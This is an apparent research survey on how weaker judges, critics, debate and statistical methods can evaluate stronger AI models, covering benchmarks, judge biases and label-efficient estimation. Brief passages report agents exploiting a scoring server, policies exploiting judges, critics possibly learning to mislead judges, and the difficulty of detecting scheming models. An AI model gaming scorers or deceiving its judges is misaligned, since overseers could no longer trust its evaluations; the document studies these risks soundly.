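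A student with unlimited labels and no such encouragement would eventually copy its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes. In reward modelling, the students of much smaller teachers often improved at first, then got worse before they had seen all the labels once. Using a simple statistical model, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds conditions under which the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a limited range, and other conditions under which more labels help, provided the student is large enough. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's advantage to how much its predictions differ from the teacher's, so a student that always agreed with its teacher couldn't outperform it.

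Burns and colleagues raised two objections to their own comparison. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a model trained on human labels may learn to do that instead of reporting what is true. A GPT-4-sized model has less reason to be good at imitating a small model's mistakes. Second, the pretraining text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, which may have made the ability easy to draw out, and no such text exists for work beyond human ability. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that most studies assume clean data, whereas real teachers and datasets often share systematic biases. Human labellers' preference for flattery would be an example.

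Anthropic returned to the problem in 2026, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student and a 0.5-billion-parameter one as the teacher. According to its *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

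This falls short of a solution because the agents could submit their predictions to a server that knew the correct labels and returned a score, and a developer with no trustworthy judge wouldn't have such a server. Some submissions exploited the scoring, and Anthropic found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. The gains also vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

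### Critics and debaters

Another approach is to help the judge by having a second model critique the answer, so that the judge has to confirm a flaw instead of finding one. If the critic names the faulty step in the 100-step argument, the judge has to assess only that step.

OpenAI researchers first tested critiques on people. Saunders and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that they also helped people find bugs in model-written code. Both groups found that critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also observed that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to criticise, so critics may not improve enough to find the flaws in better models' answers.

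*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested a more adversarial arrangement, in which two models argue in front of a judge and each tries to win. If one makes a false claim, exposing it helps the other win, and the judge only needs to follow the exchange. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

How much debate helps depends on whether the judge can see the same information as the debaters. In some experiments, debate often beat consultancy when the debaters had read a passage that the judge couldn't see, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. So some of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from the judge reasoning better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains when they gave weak judges the full problem in mathematics, coding and logic.

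*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this harder case. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither format makes a model argue for something it would reject.

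The tasks were 976 programming problems, which could be checked with test cases, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which give examples of a hidden rule for transforming grids of coloured squares. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by the strong model | Solved alone by the judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
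|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The Gemini result is the most relevant to weak judges, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but graded solutions much better with a critic's help. Finding the rule behind a puzzle is hard, but if the critic flags the third example as one that a proposed rule gets wrong, the judge can check that example.

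In the three successful pairings, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but was still significant.

The failures show that it isn't enough for checking to be easier than producing. In every pairing, the strong model was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones (76–91% accuracy) than at solving the problems (60–74%). This comparison somewhat overstates how much easier checking is, since random guessing would get half the verdicts right but almost none of the solutions. The pairings differed in whether the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. In the two that failed, it was no better, so it could not help the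 judge.

The judges in those pairings also checked the solutions themselves less often when a critic was present. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and looked for signs that it had worked through the solution. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 67–82% of cases in consultancy but only 16–31% with a critic, where it instead summarised what the two sides had said. In the successful pairings, the judges still checked in at least 91% of the reviewed cases with a critic.

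The whole gain from debate came from the critic's opening statement, and later speeches rarely changed a verdict. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge decides.

The experiment covered only five pairings, so the conditions for success are only a plausible hypothesis, and stronger models in general may just be better at debate. The researchers also measured label quality but did not train a policy on the labels. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critic, so they had mostly acquired the critic's ability to spot errors. Relying on that ability is fine while the critic is honest, but a critic trained to win might learn to mislead the judge, and this experiment doesn't test whether a weak judge would notice.

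### Research that people can't reliably judge

Many developers hope to have AI agents do much of the research on keeping later models safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, is a co-author.

They distinguish fuzzy tasks from tasks that are hard to supervise, which people often confuse. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but people may still judge it well, as when they say whether a photograph contains a bus. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of it is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but safety researchers might discover a similar mistake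 only after a dangerous model is in use.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about deciding whether the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. It isn't safe to test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much each result matters and combine them.

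Combining the results of several studies is difficult even if every study is sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance is at least 5%. Agents trained the same way would tend to share such assumptions.

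Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will be those that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this prediction but don't measure it, though the same pressure led policies to exploit judges in the experiments on over-optimisation.

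They doubt that either of the main remedies will carry over. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill to transfer. For example, people might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then design better ones. But they can't tell whether the skill has transferred unless they can tell whether a new test is good. The results on weak-to-strong generalisation don't solve this problem, because the researchers always had correct labels to measure success against.

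The other remedy is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does. This works best for a deductive argument, where one bad step is enough to reject the conclusion. The parts of a safety assessment are uncertain and connected, and some are still matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Existing forms of debate have no good way to combine such parts into an overall judgement.

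One reply is to automate only research whose results can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) takes this approach, citing the warning by Bowkis and colleagues. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce known faults such as deception and sycophancy, and their methods were scored on benchmarks chosen in advance. After six hours, the agents' methods on average beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had each spent up to eight hours on theirs. So useful safety research doesn't always need a judge of open-ended work. But somebody still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure what matters, and Bowkis and colleagues consider that kind of judgement hard to supervise.

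A better reply starts from their concession that breaking up a task is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, even if the parts are still hard. Gemini 3 Flash's improvement on puzzles it mostly couldn't solve is a small example, though each puzzle had a definite answer. To find out whether the same holds for research, Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. Non-experts would judge the work with and without a critic or a debate, and comparing their verdicts with the experts' would show how much the help improved them. For questions that were too hard even for experts at the time, researchers could use finished projects whose results came out after the model's training data ended.

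## How can a judge be tested, and how many human labels does that take?

Developers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with more trusted ones from people, answer keys or better models, so the circular need for a capable judge applies to testing too. Automatic scores can reduce the number of human labels needed, but by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. A developer still needs several hundred human labels to measure a pass rate near 90% to within two percentage points.

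Published scores for judges sometimes rest on few trusted verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on tasks such as spotting harmful or untrue answers, and concluded that several with 32 billion or more parameters agree closely with human judgement. One annotator supplied that human judgement, labelling all 534 test items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge of code quality on 54 cases. Experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39. The paper therefore mostly measured agreement with another model, which it lists as a weakness.

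### Where the benchmarks get their right answers

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model gets a point whenever it scores the better one higher. The researchers mostly chose pairs in which one answer is better for a clear reason. Each coding pair has a correct program and one with a bug, and each mathematics pair has a reference solution and a model's wrong one. In the safety section, the better answer refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that only sounds dangerous. Many of the chat pairs have one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, and people checked the labels.

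The best open model in the paper scored 89.0 overall. Later reward models reached 97% on the reasoning pairs, according to *JudgeBench*, possibly because developers had trained on some of the same data. By then a high score was weak evidence that a model would be useful in training, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that the top models' scores were negatively correlated with the results of RLHF.

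*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. The last column gives the results of the reward model with the best average (84.1%), which has only 8 billion parameters.

| Section | Prompts | How the researchers know which answer is right | Top model's score |
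|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently agree on whether each answer is accurate | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 160 | A program checks the answer | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Models' answers are put to a majority vote, then people check every item | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric, then people check every item | 96.7% |
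| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" | 102 | People write and check the items with some help from models | 81.2% |

A quarter of the prompts are in the factuality section, where two LLM judges produced the labels and the researchers only spot-checked them. A new judge that notices an error both labelling models missed loses a point even though it is correct. This matters little while judges are less accurate than the labels, but the section can't show that a judge is more accurate than they are.

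*JudgeBench* gets its labels from answer keys and test cases. GPT-4o answered hard exam, logic, mathematics and programming questions several times each. The researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, then paired a right answer with a wrong one, which produced 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't pick the winner by recognising the better model.

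The judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a mistake. Random guessing would score 50% if the judge kept the same pick in both orders, but only 25% if it guessed again for each order. Several specially trained judges scored 35% or 40%, which may therefore reflect inconsistency more than bad judgement. The best score in the paper was 80.9%, by OpenAI's o3-mini with its highest reasoning setting.

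Pairs made this way are especially hard to judge for the model that wrote the answers, because the wrong ones contain mistakes that this model tends to make. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers. Some of the drop is because Claude's pairs were harder in general, since even GPT-4o scored slightly lower on them (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%). A developer whose policy grades its own answers should expect a score closer to Claude's 44.8%.

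Scores for late-2026 models are scarce. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT-6, which picked the right answer out of four on 75% of 100 prompts from RewardBench 2. With so few prompts, the margin of error is more than eight points either way. The sample also differs from the official test, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in 2025. So the result can't show whether judges have improved since then, but it gives no sign that the benchmark has become too easy.

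### Mistakes with a pattern

An accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes with a pattern do more harm than random ones.

The simplest pattern is a preference for the first or second answer shown. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small or inexpensive models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave conflicting verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The usual remedy is to judge both orders, which doubles the number of judgments, and then decide how to score the conflicts. Lee and colleagues averaged them, Zheng and colleagues called them ties and *JudgeBench* counts them as mistakes, so the same judge could get quite different scores under the three methods.

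Length and style are harder to separate from quality, because a longer or tidier answer may really be better. One test uses pairs in which the worse answer looks better. RewardBench has a section with many such pairs, some written to fool LLM judges. Starling-RM-34B, one of the better reward models of its time, got 96.9% of the ordinary chat pairs right but only 57.2% in this section. Lambert and colleagues found that even the top model got only 76.8%. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a judge called JEV scored 73% on the RewardBench 2 sample and GPT-6 scored 75%, but the paper warns that judges with similar scores there differed greatly in how much misleading style affected them.

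The usual remedy for a judge's bias is a statistical adjustment, such as the correction for length that Stiennon and colleagues applied to their summaries. This works only for a bias that somebody has identified. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt doubt that anyone could list and correct every bias a judge has (*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, 2024).

Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *K-Bench* (2026) had language models score each other's work on real requests from scientists in August 2026. The table compares the scores given by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the average from the other judges.

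| Model whose work was scored | Other judges' average | GPT-5.6 Sol's score | Points by which GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.11 | 7.90 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.36 | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.22 | 6.40 | 1.82 |

GPT-5.6 Sol graded its rivals' work more strictly than the other judges did, but its own work barely more strictly. It scored itself well above Claude Opus 5, while the other judges put Claude slightly ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol might have noticed real faults in its rivals' work that the other judges missed, so scientists would have to judge the same work to settle which side was right.

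Using a judge from a different company may not be enough to prevent self-preference. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) recommends using such a judge, but acknowledges that the judge in its own chatbot tests came from the same family as one of the models being compared. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to which model wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could also favour another company's model that was trained on similar text.

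Some judges give different verdicts when they grade the same item more than once. Grynets and colleagues used a judge to test software that moves databases from one system to another. The judge gave a different verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, set to zero. Voting over several runs reduces this kind of noise.

Averages are much more stable than single verdicts. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole test ten times with the same small Qwen judge, the judge's overall inconsistency score, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically varied by about 0.0015. Unstable verdicts are therefore a bigger problem for training than for a leaderboard.

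Replacing the judge with a newer model can also change the results. Zheng and colleagues expected this to shift scores for single answers more than comparisons between answers. But comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for 10 answers and 4,950 for 100.

Using one fixed version of a judge prevents changes of model but not variation between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines how that variation affects leaderboards, using pairs of models with a known order, such as Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these orders come from companies' own product ranges, some from public leaderboards and at least one from the researchers' expectations. The paper describes the orders from leaderboards as plausible, not authoritative.

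### Why a panel is less independent than it looks

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

Now suppose that half of each judge's mistakes are shared, so every judge is wrong on the same 10% of questions. The majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and no panel of any size can do better than 90%. The judges agree on the questions they all get wrong, so a unanimous verdict can still be wrong.

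The three judges in Zhou's panel accepted more of the same wrong answers than independent judges would have. Such overlap is to be expected, because companies train their models on much of the same web text, and many fine-tune them on answers written by other companies' models. Mixing model families can still help. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human ratings better than one large judge did. But to know how much a particular panel helps, a developer has to measure how often its judges are wrong about the same answers, which again takes trusted labels.

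### How a judge with high agreement can get the ranking wrong

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's agreement with people, which researchers often cite in its defense, is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4, for example, reached 85% agreement on MT-Bench, excluding ties. A judge that agrees with people about 85% of a model's answers could overstate the model's pass rate by up to 15 percentage points if all its mistakes are passing bad answers, or understate it by up to 15 if they are all failing good ones. It could also overstate one model's rate and understate another's, so without further information, 85% agreement guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by two or three points, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement of about 99%.

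This can happen without favouritism. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A is right 85% of the time and model B 95%, and both correctly answer every question that the judge gets right.

| | Correct answers | Matches the judge where it is right | Matches the judge where it is wrong | Judge's score |
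|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 80% | 15% | 95% |
| Model B | 95% | 80% | 5% | 85% |

The better model gets the lower score because it disagrees with the judge more often when the judge is wrong. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly. But Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which had 79% accuracy on the large multiple-choice test MMLU, to rank the ten leading models of July 2024, and the ranking was badly out of order.

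A much worse judge can sometimes rank models well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked the models in almost exactly the right order. For ranking, treating all models alike matters more than usually being right.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, simple arithmetic can correct its scores. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. The share of all answers it passes is then

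$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \times \text{true rate} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

and solving for the true rate gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and it passes 60% of a model's answers. The true pass rate is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 450 of the 500 good ones and 150 of the 500 bad ones, for a total of 600.

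If the true positive rate is really 0.8, the true pass rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. An error of 0.1 in the true positive rate has therefore moved the result by ten points. There are now 600 good answers, of which the judge passes 480, and 400 bad ones, of which it passes 120. The judge still passes 600 in total, so we can't distinguish the two cases from its scores alone, however many we collect.

Distinguishing 0.8 from 0.9 takes a fair number of labels. In each row below, the judge passed 90% of the answers that people had labelled as good. The other columns give the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate and the corresponding range of corrected pass rates, assuming a false positive rate of exactly 0.3.

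| Good answers labelled by people | Range for the true positive rate | Range for the corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70–0.97 | 45–75% |
| 100 | 0.83–0.94 | 47–57% |
| 400 | 0.87–0.93 | 48–53% |

The developer also has to estimate the false positive rate, which widens these ranges. With 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled, the corrected pass rate is uncertain by about nine points either way. If people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the same model, the share they passed would give the pass rate to within seven points, without using the judge. A developer who uses a few labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then applies this formula can get a less precise pass rate than one who ignores the judge.

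The correction is more useful when the error rates come from a large set of labels collected earlier, but those rates have to hold for the model being tested. A judge that rarely passed an old model's bad answers may pass many more of a new model's, since the new model's mistakes are likely to be subtler. If the new model was trained by reinforcement learning against the same judge, the judge's false positive rate will almost certainly have risen.

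The correction also works badly for weak judges because it divides by the difference between the two rates. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 multiply an error in the observed rate by about 1.7, while rates of 0.6 and 0.5 multiply it by 10.

### Combining many scores with few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two ingredients, many judge scores and a few human labels, but avoids estimating the error rates separately. People label a small random sample of $n$ answers, and the judge scores those and a much larger number $N$ of others. The estimate is

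$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \text{judge}}_{\text{judge's average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (\text{human} - \text{judge})}_{\text{correction}}$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge both label another 200 answers, of which people pass 48% and the judge passes 58%. The judge's pass rate is ten points too high on this sample, so we subtract ten points from 60% and estimate that people would pass 50% of the 10,000 answers.

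The same calculation can start from the human labels. People passed 48% of their sample. The judge passed 58% of that sample and 60% elsewhere, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual. Adding the two-point difference to 48% gives 50%. The judge is used only to estimate how unusual the labelled sample was. Even if the judge is badly biased, the estimate is right on average, because the bias appears in both the 58% and the 60% and cancels out.

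Some of the two-point difference is noise from the judge, so it is better to count only part of it. For a judge with true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.3 and a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the best share to count is about 0.6. The margin of error is 6.9 points with human labels alone, 6.1 with the basic version, and 5.5 with the weighted version, which counts only that share. With the weighted version, 200 human labels give about the same precision as 320 would alone.

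Dorner and colleagues give a formula for the most that a judge can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones on a model's answers, even unlimited judge scores can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

They prove that no method can do better if it is right on average, draws its labels at random and treats the judge as a black box that outputs pass or fail. The correlation in the example is about 0.61, so the limit is 1.6. A correlation of 0.9 would raise it to 5.3.

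### Why the saving stops at half

The main theorem in "Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier" shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model it is judging. In that case, using the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, so each makes 100 mistakes. The proof considers the different ways the judge's mistakes could be distributed. In the best case for a good model, the judge catches every failure and its only mistakes are failing good answers. Here it would fail all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Nobody would need to check the answers it passes, but an answer it fails would have only a 50% chance of being bad.

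All the remaining uncertainty is in those 200 answers, and it is 56% of the original uncertainty about a randomly chosen answer. Each human label is therefore worth 1.8 times as much as before. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the judge would fail 20 answers, 10 of them wrongly, and the factor would be 1.98. The factor approaches 2 as both improve but never reaches it, because the judge always makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

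Measuring a 90% pass rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 human labels without a judge. With the best possible judge of 90% accuracy, it still takes about 480.

In experiments, the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. Letting judges give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

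The limit assumes that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. If the judge makes fewer, the limit rises in proportion. A judge with half as many mistakes could reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to 4, and one with a tenth as many by a factor of up to 20. The theorem is therefore no obstacle on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. It also applies to human labellers. If crowdworkers are right less often than the model they grade, their votes can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

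Newer methods try to get more out of a small number of labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, search for the failure rate and the two judge error rates that together best explain all the human labels and judge scores. With few labels, this search can settle on implausible error rates, so they restrict each rate to a range. They calculate the ranges from the labelled answers, and the ranges narrow as labels accumulate. For example, if the judge has correctly passed 18 out of 20 good answers, the search keeps its true positive rate between about 0.78 and 0.94.

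The restriction can bias the estimate slightly, but it makes the estimate vary less. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, and estimating the error rates separately for each group, reduced the mean squared error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative. If mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, as it usually does, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

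### Testing a judge without any labels

A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and finding contradictions takes no human labels. Feng and colleagues built a test called SAGE on this idea. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. One score counts the pairs for which the verdict changes with the order. The other counts how many verdicts would have to change to make a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does badly on the second score even if its verdicts are the same in both orders.

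In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to what a judge grades in reinforcement learning. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard version, and the best of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the cases. Feng and colleagues think judges apply different standards to different pairs. When they had judges write a rubric for the question first, verdicts that depended on the order became 16% less common.

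More consistent judges also tended to be more accurate. Across thirteen models, the rank correlation between the first score and results on RewardBench 2 was 0.89. A developer choosing among ordinary models could use SAGE as a cheap first filter.

But a judge that always prefers the longer answer would get perfect scores on both measures, because its verdicts wouldn't depend on the order of the answers and its rankings would never contain a contradiction. Consistency tests can therefore show that a judge is unreliable, but not that it is right. The correlation of 0.89 comes from models that nobody had selected or trained for consistency, and it might not hold if developers began to do so. Finding the correlation also required a labelled benchmark.

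Comparing judges with each other has a similar limit. DeShong and colleagues wanted a judge for a small model that coaches dental hygiene students, but had no expert grades. They screened five candidates by looking for missing or constant scores, comparing the judges' scores and testing whether any judge favoured models from its own family. On six of seven measures, two judges that could run locally agreed with two commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. The screening also found practical faults, such as answers that had been cut off.

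One commercial judge reported invented facts where no other judge did. Screening can't show whether this judge was wrong or the others missed them. DeShong and colleagues say that judges who share a bias can agree and still be inaccurate. They leave the last stage of their procedure, grading by dental hygiene experts, for later.

Human labels have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Feng and colleagues gave people their consistency test, the verdicts conflicted on about a third of the harder pairs, more often than the best models' verdicts did. Carelessness doesn't explain the conflicts, since graduate-level researchers in a related experiment took over ten minutes per comparison. One person's verdict is a poor standard for testing a judge on work this difficult. Several experts may have to label each item, which multiplies the number of labels needed on the tasks where experts are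 most expensive.

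## Are the best models of 2026 good enough to judge expert work?

The best models of 2026 can judge some expert work but not all. Former journal editors preferred a model's reviews of research papers to those of well-paid experts, and models can often identify which of two published papers academia rewarded more. They have done much worse at choosing between similar plans for research that nobody has carried out. Some models also rate a model's prose above an expert's, possibly for reasons that have little to do with quality.

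### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each one. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

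The discussion was necessary because the researchers hardly agreed at first. A researcher's initial preference between two proposals matched the preferences of people outside the discussion pair only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only judgements about which the researcher felt strongly confident. Some of the early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

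For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs with a confident preference and scores that differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Selecting the best model also inflates the result, because if all 19 guessed independently, the highest score would typically be close to 60%. But luck may not fully explain Fable 5's score. When Baig and colleagues let it reason more, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model in that experiment improved in both settings.

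Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. If 19 models guessed on 92 pairs, the lowest score would typically be about that, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that a model tends to prefer the worse option.

Fable 5 seems to have done worse when both proposals answered the same question. Of the 92 pairs, 74 compared proposals for different questions, and Fable 5 got 69% of those right. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Judges had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that this criterion drove 42% of their predictions on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the rest. Removing the question from the prompt raised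 the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. So part of the failure came from applying the wrong criterion, which may be easier to fix than an inability to recognise good research.

Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

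A more basic objection is that neither the researchers nor the models reviewed the proposals in much depth. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models typically spent a few thousand tokens at most on a comparison. A funder deciding whether to pay for months of work would want a more thorough review from either. The researchers, unlike the models, could also change their minds after talking to a colleague. Before that discussion, their agreement was 53%, as close to chance as most of the models' scores, although that figure includes close calls that the final test leaves out. The comparison therefore shows only that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals.

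Nobody carried out the proposals, either, so the test measures only whether a model shares the taste of ten researchers, who could all be wrong about what would work.

### Reviewing finished articles

The evidence most favourable to models comes from peer review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) collected 134 human reviews of 124 drafts from a Harvard service that pays scholars to review papers before journal submission. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high in quality.

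Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice. For one review, it had only the manuscript and the guidelines the human reviewers followed. For the other, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

An AI judge then compared the human and AI reviews. King and Worthington used GPT-5.5 so that the judge and the AI reviewer would come from different companies. Before seeing the reviews, the judge read each draft and listed the topics a review should cover, so that reviewers wouldn't lose points for not discussing figures when a paper had none. It preferred the AI reviews in every area. This is weak evidence by itself, since models often prefer text written by other models, so King and Worthington tested for that bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found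 that incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews as in the human ones, and that the AI reviews cited no invented sources.

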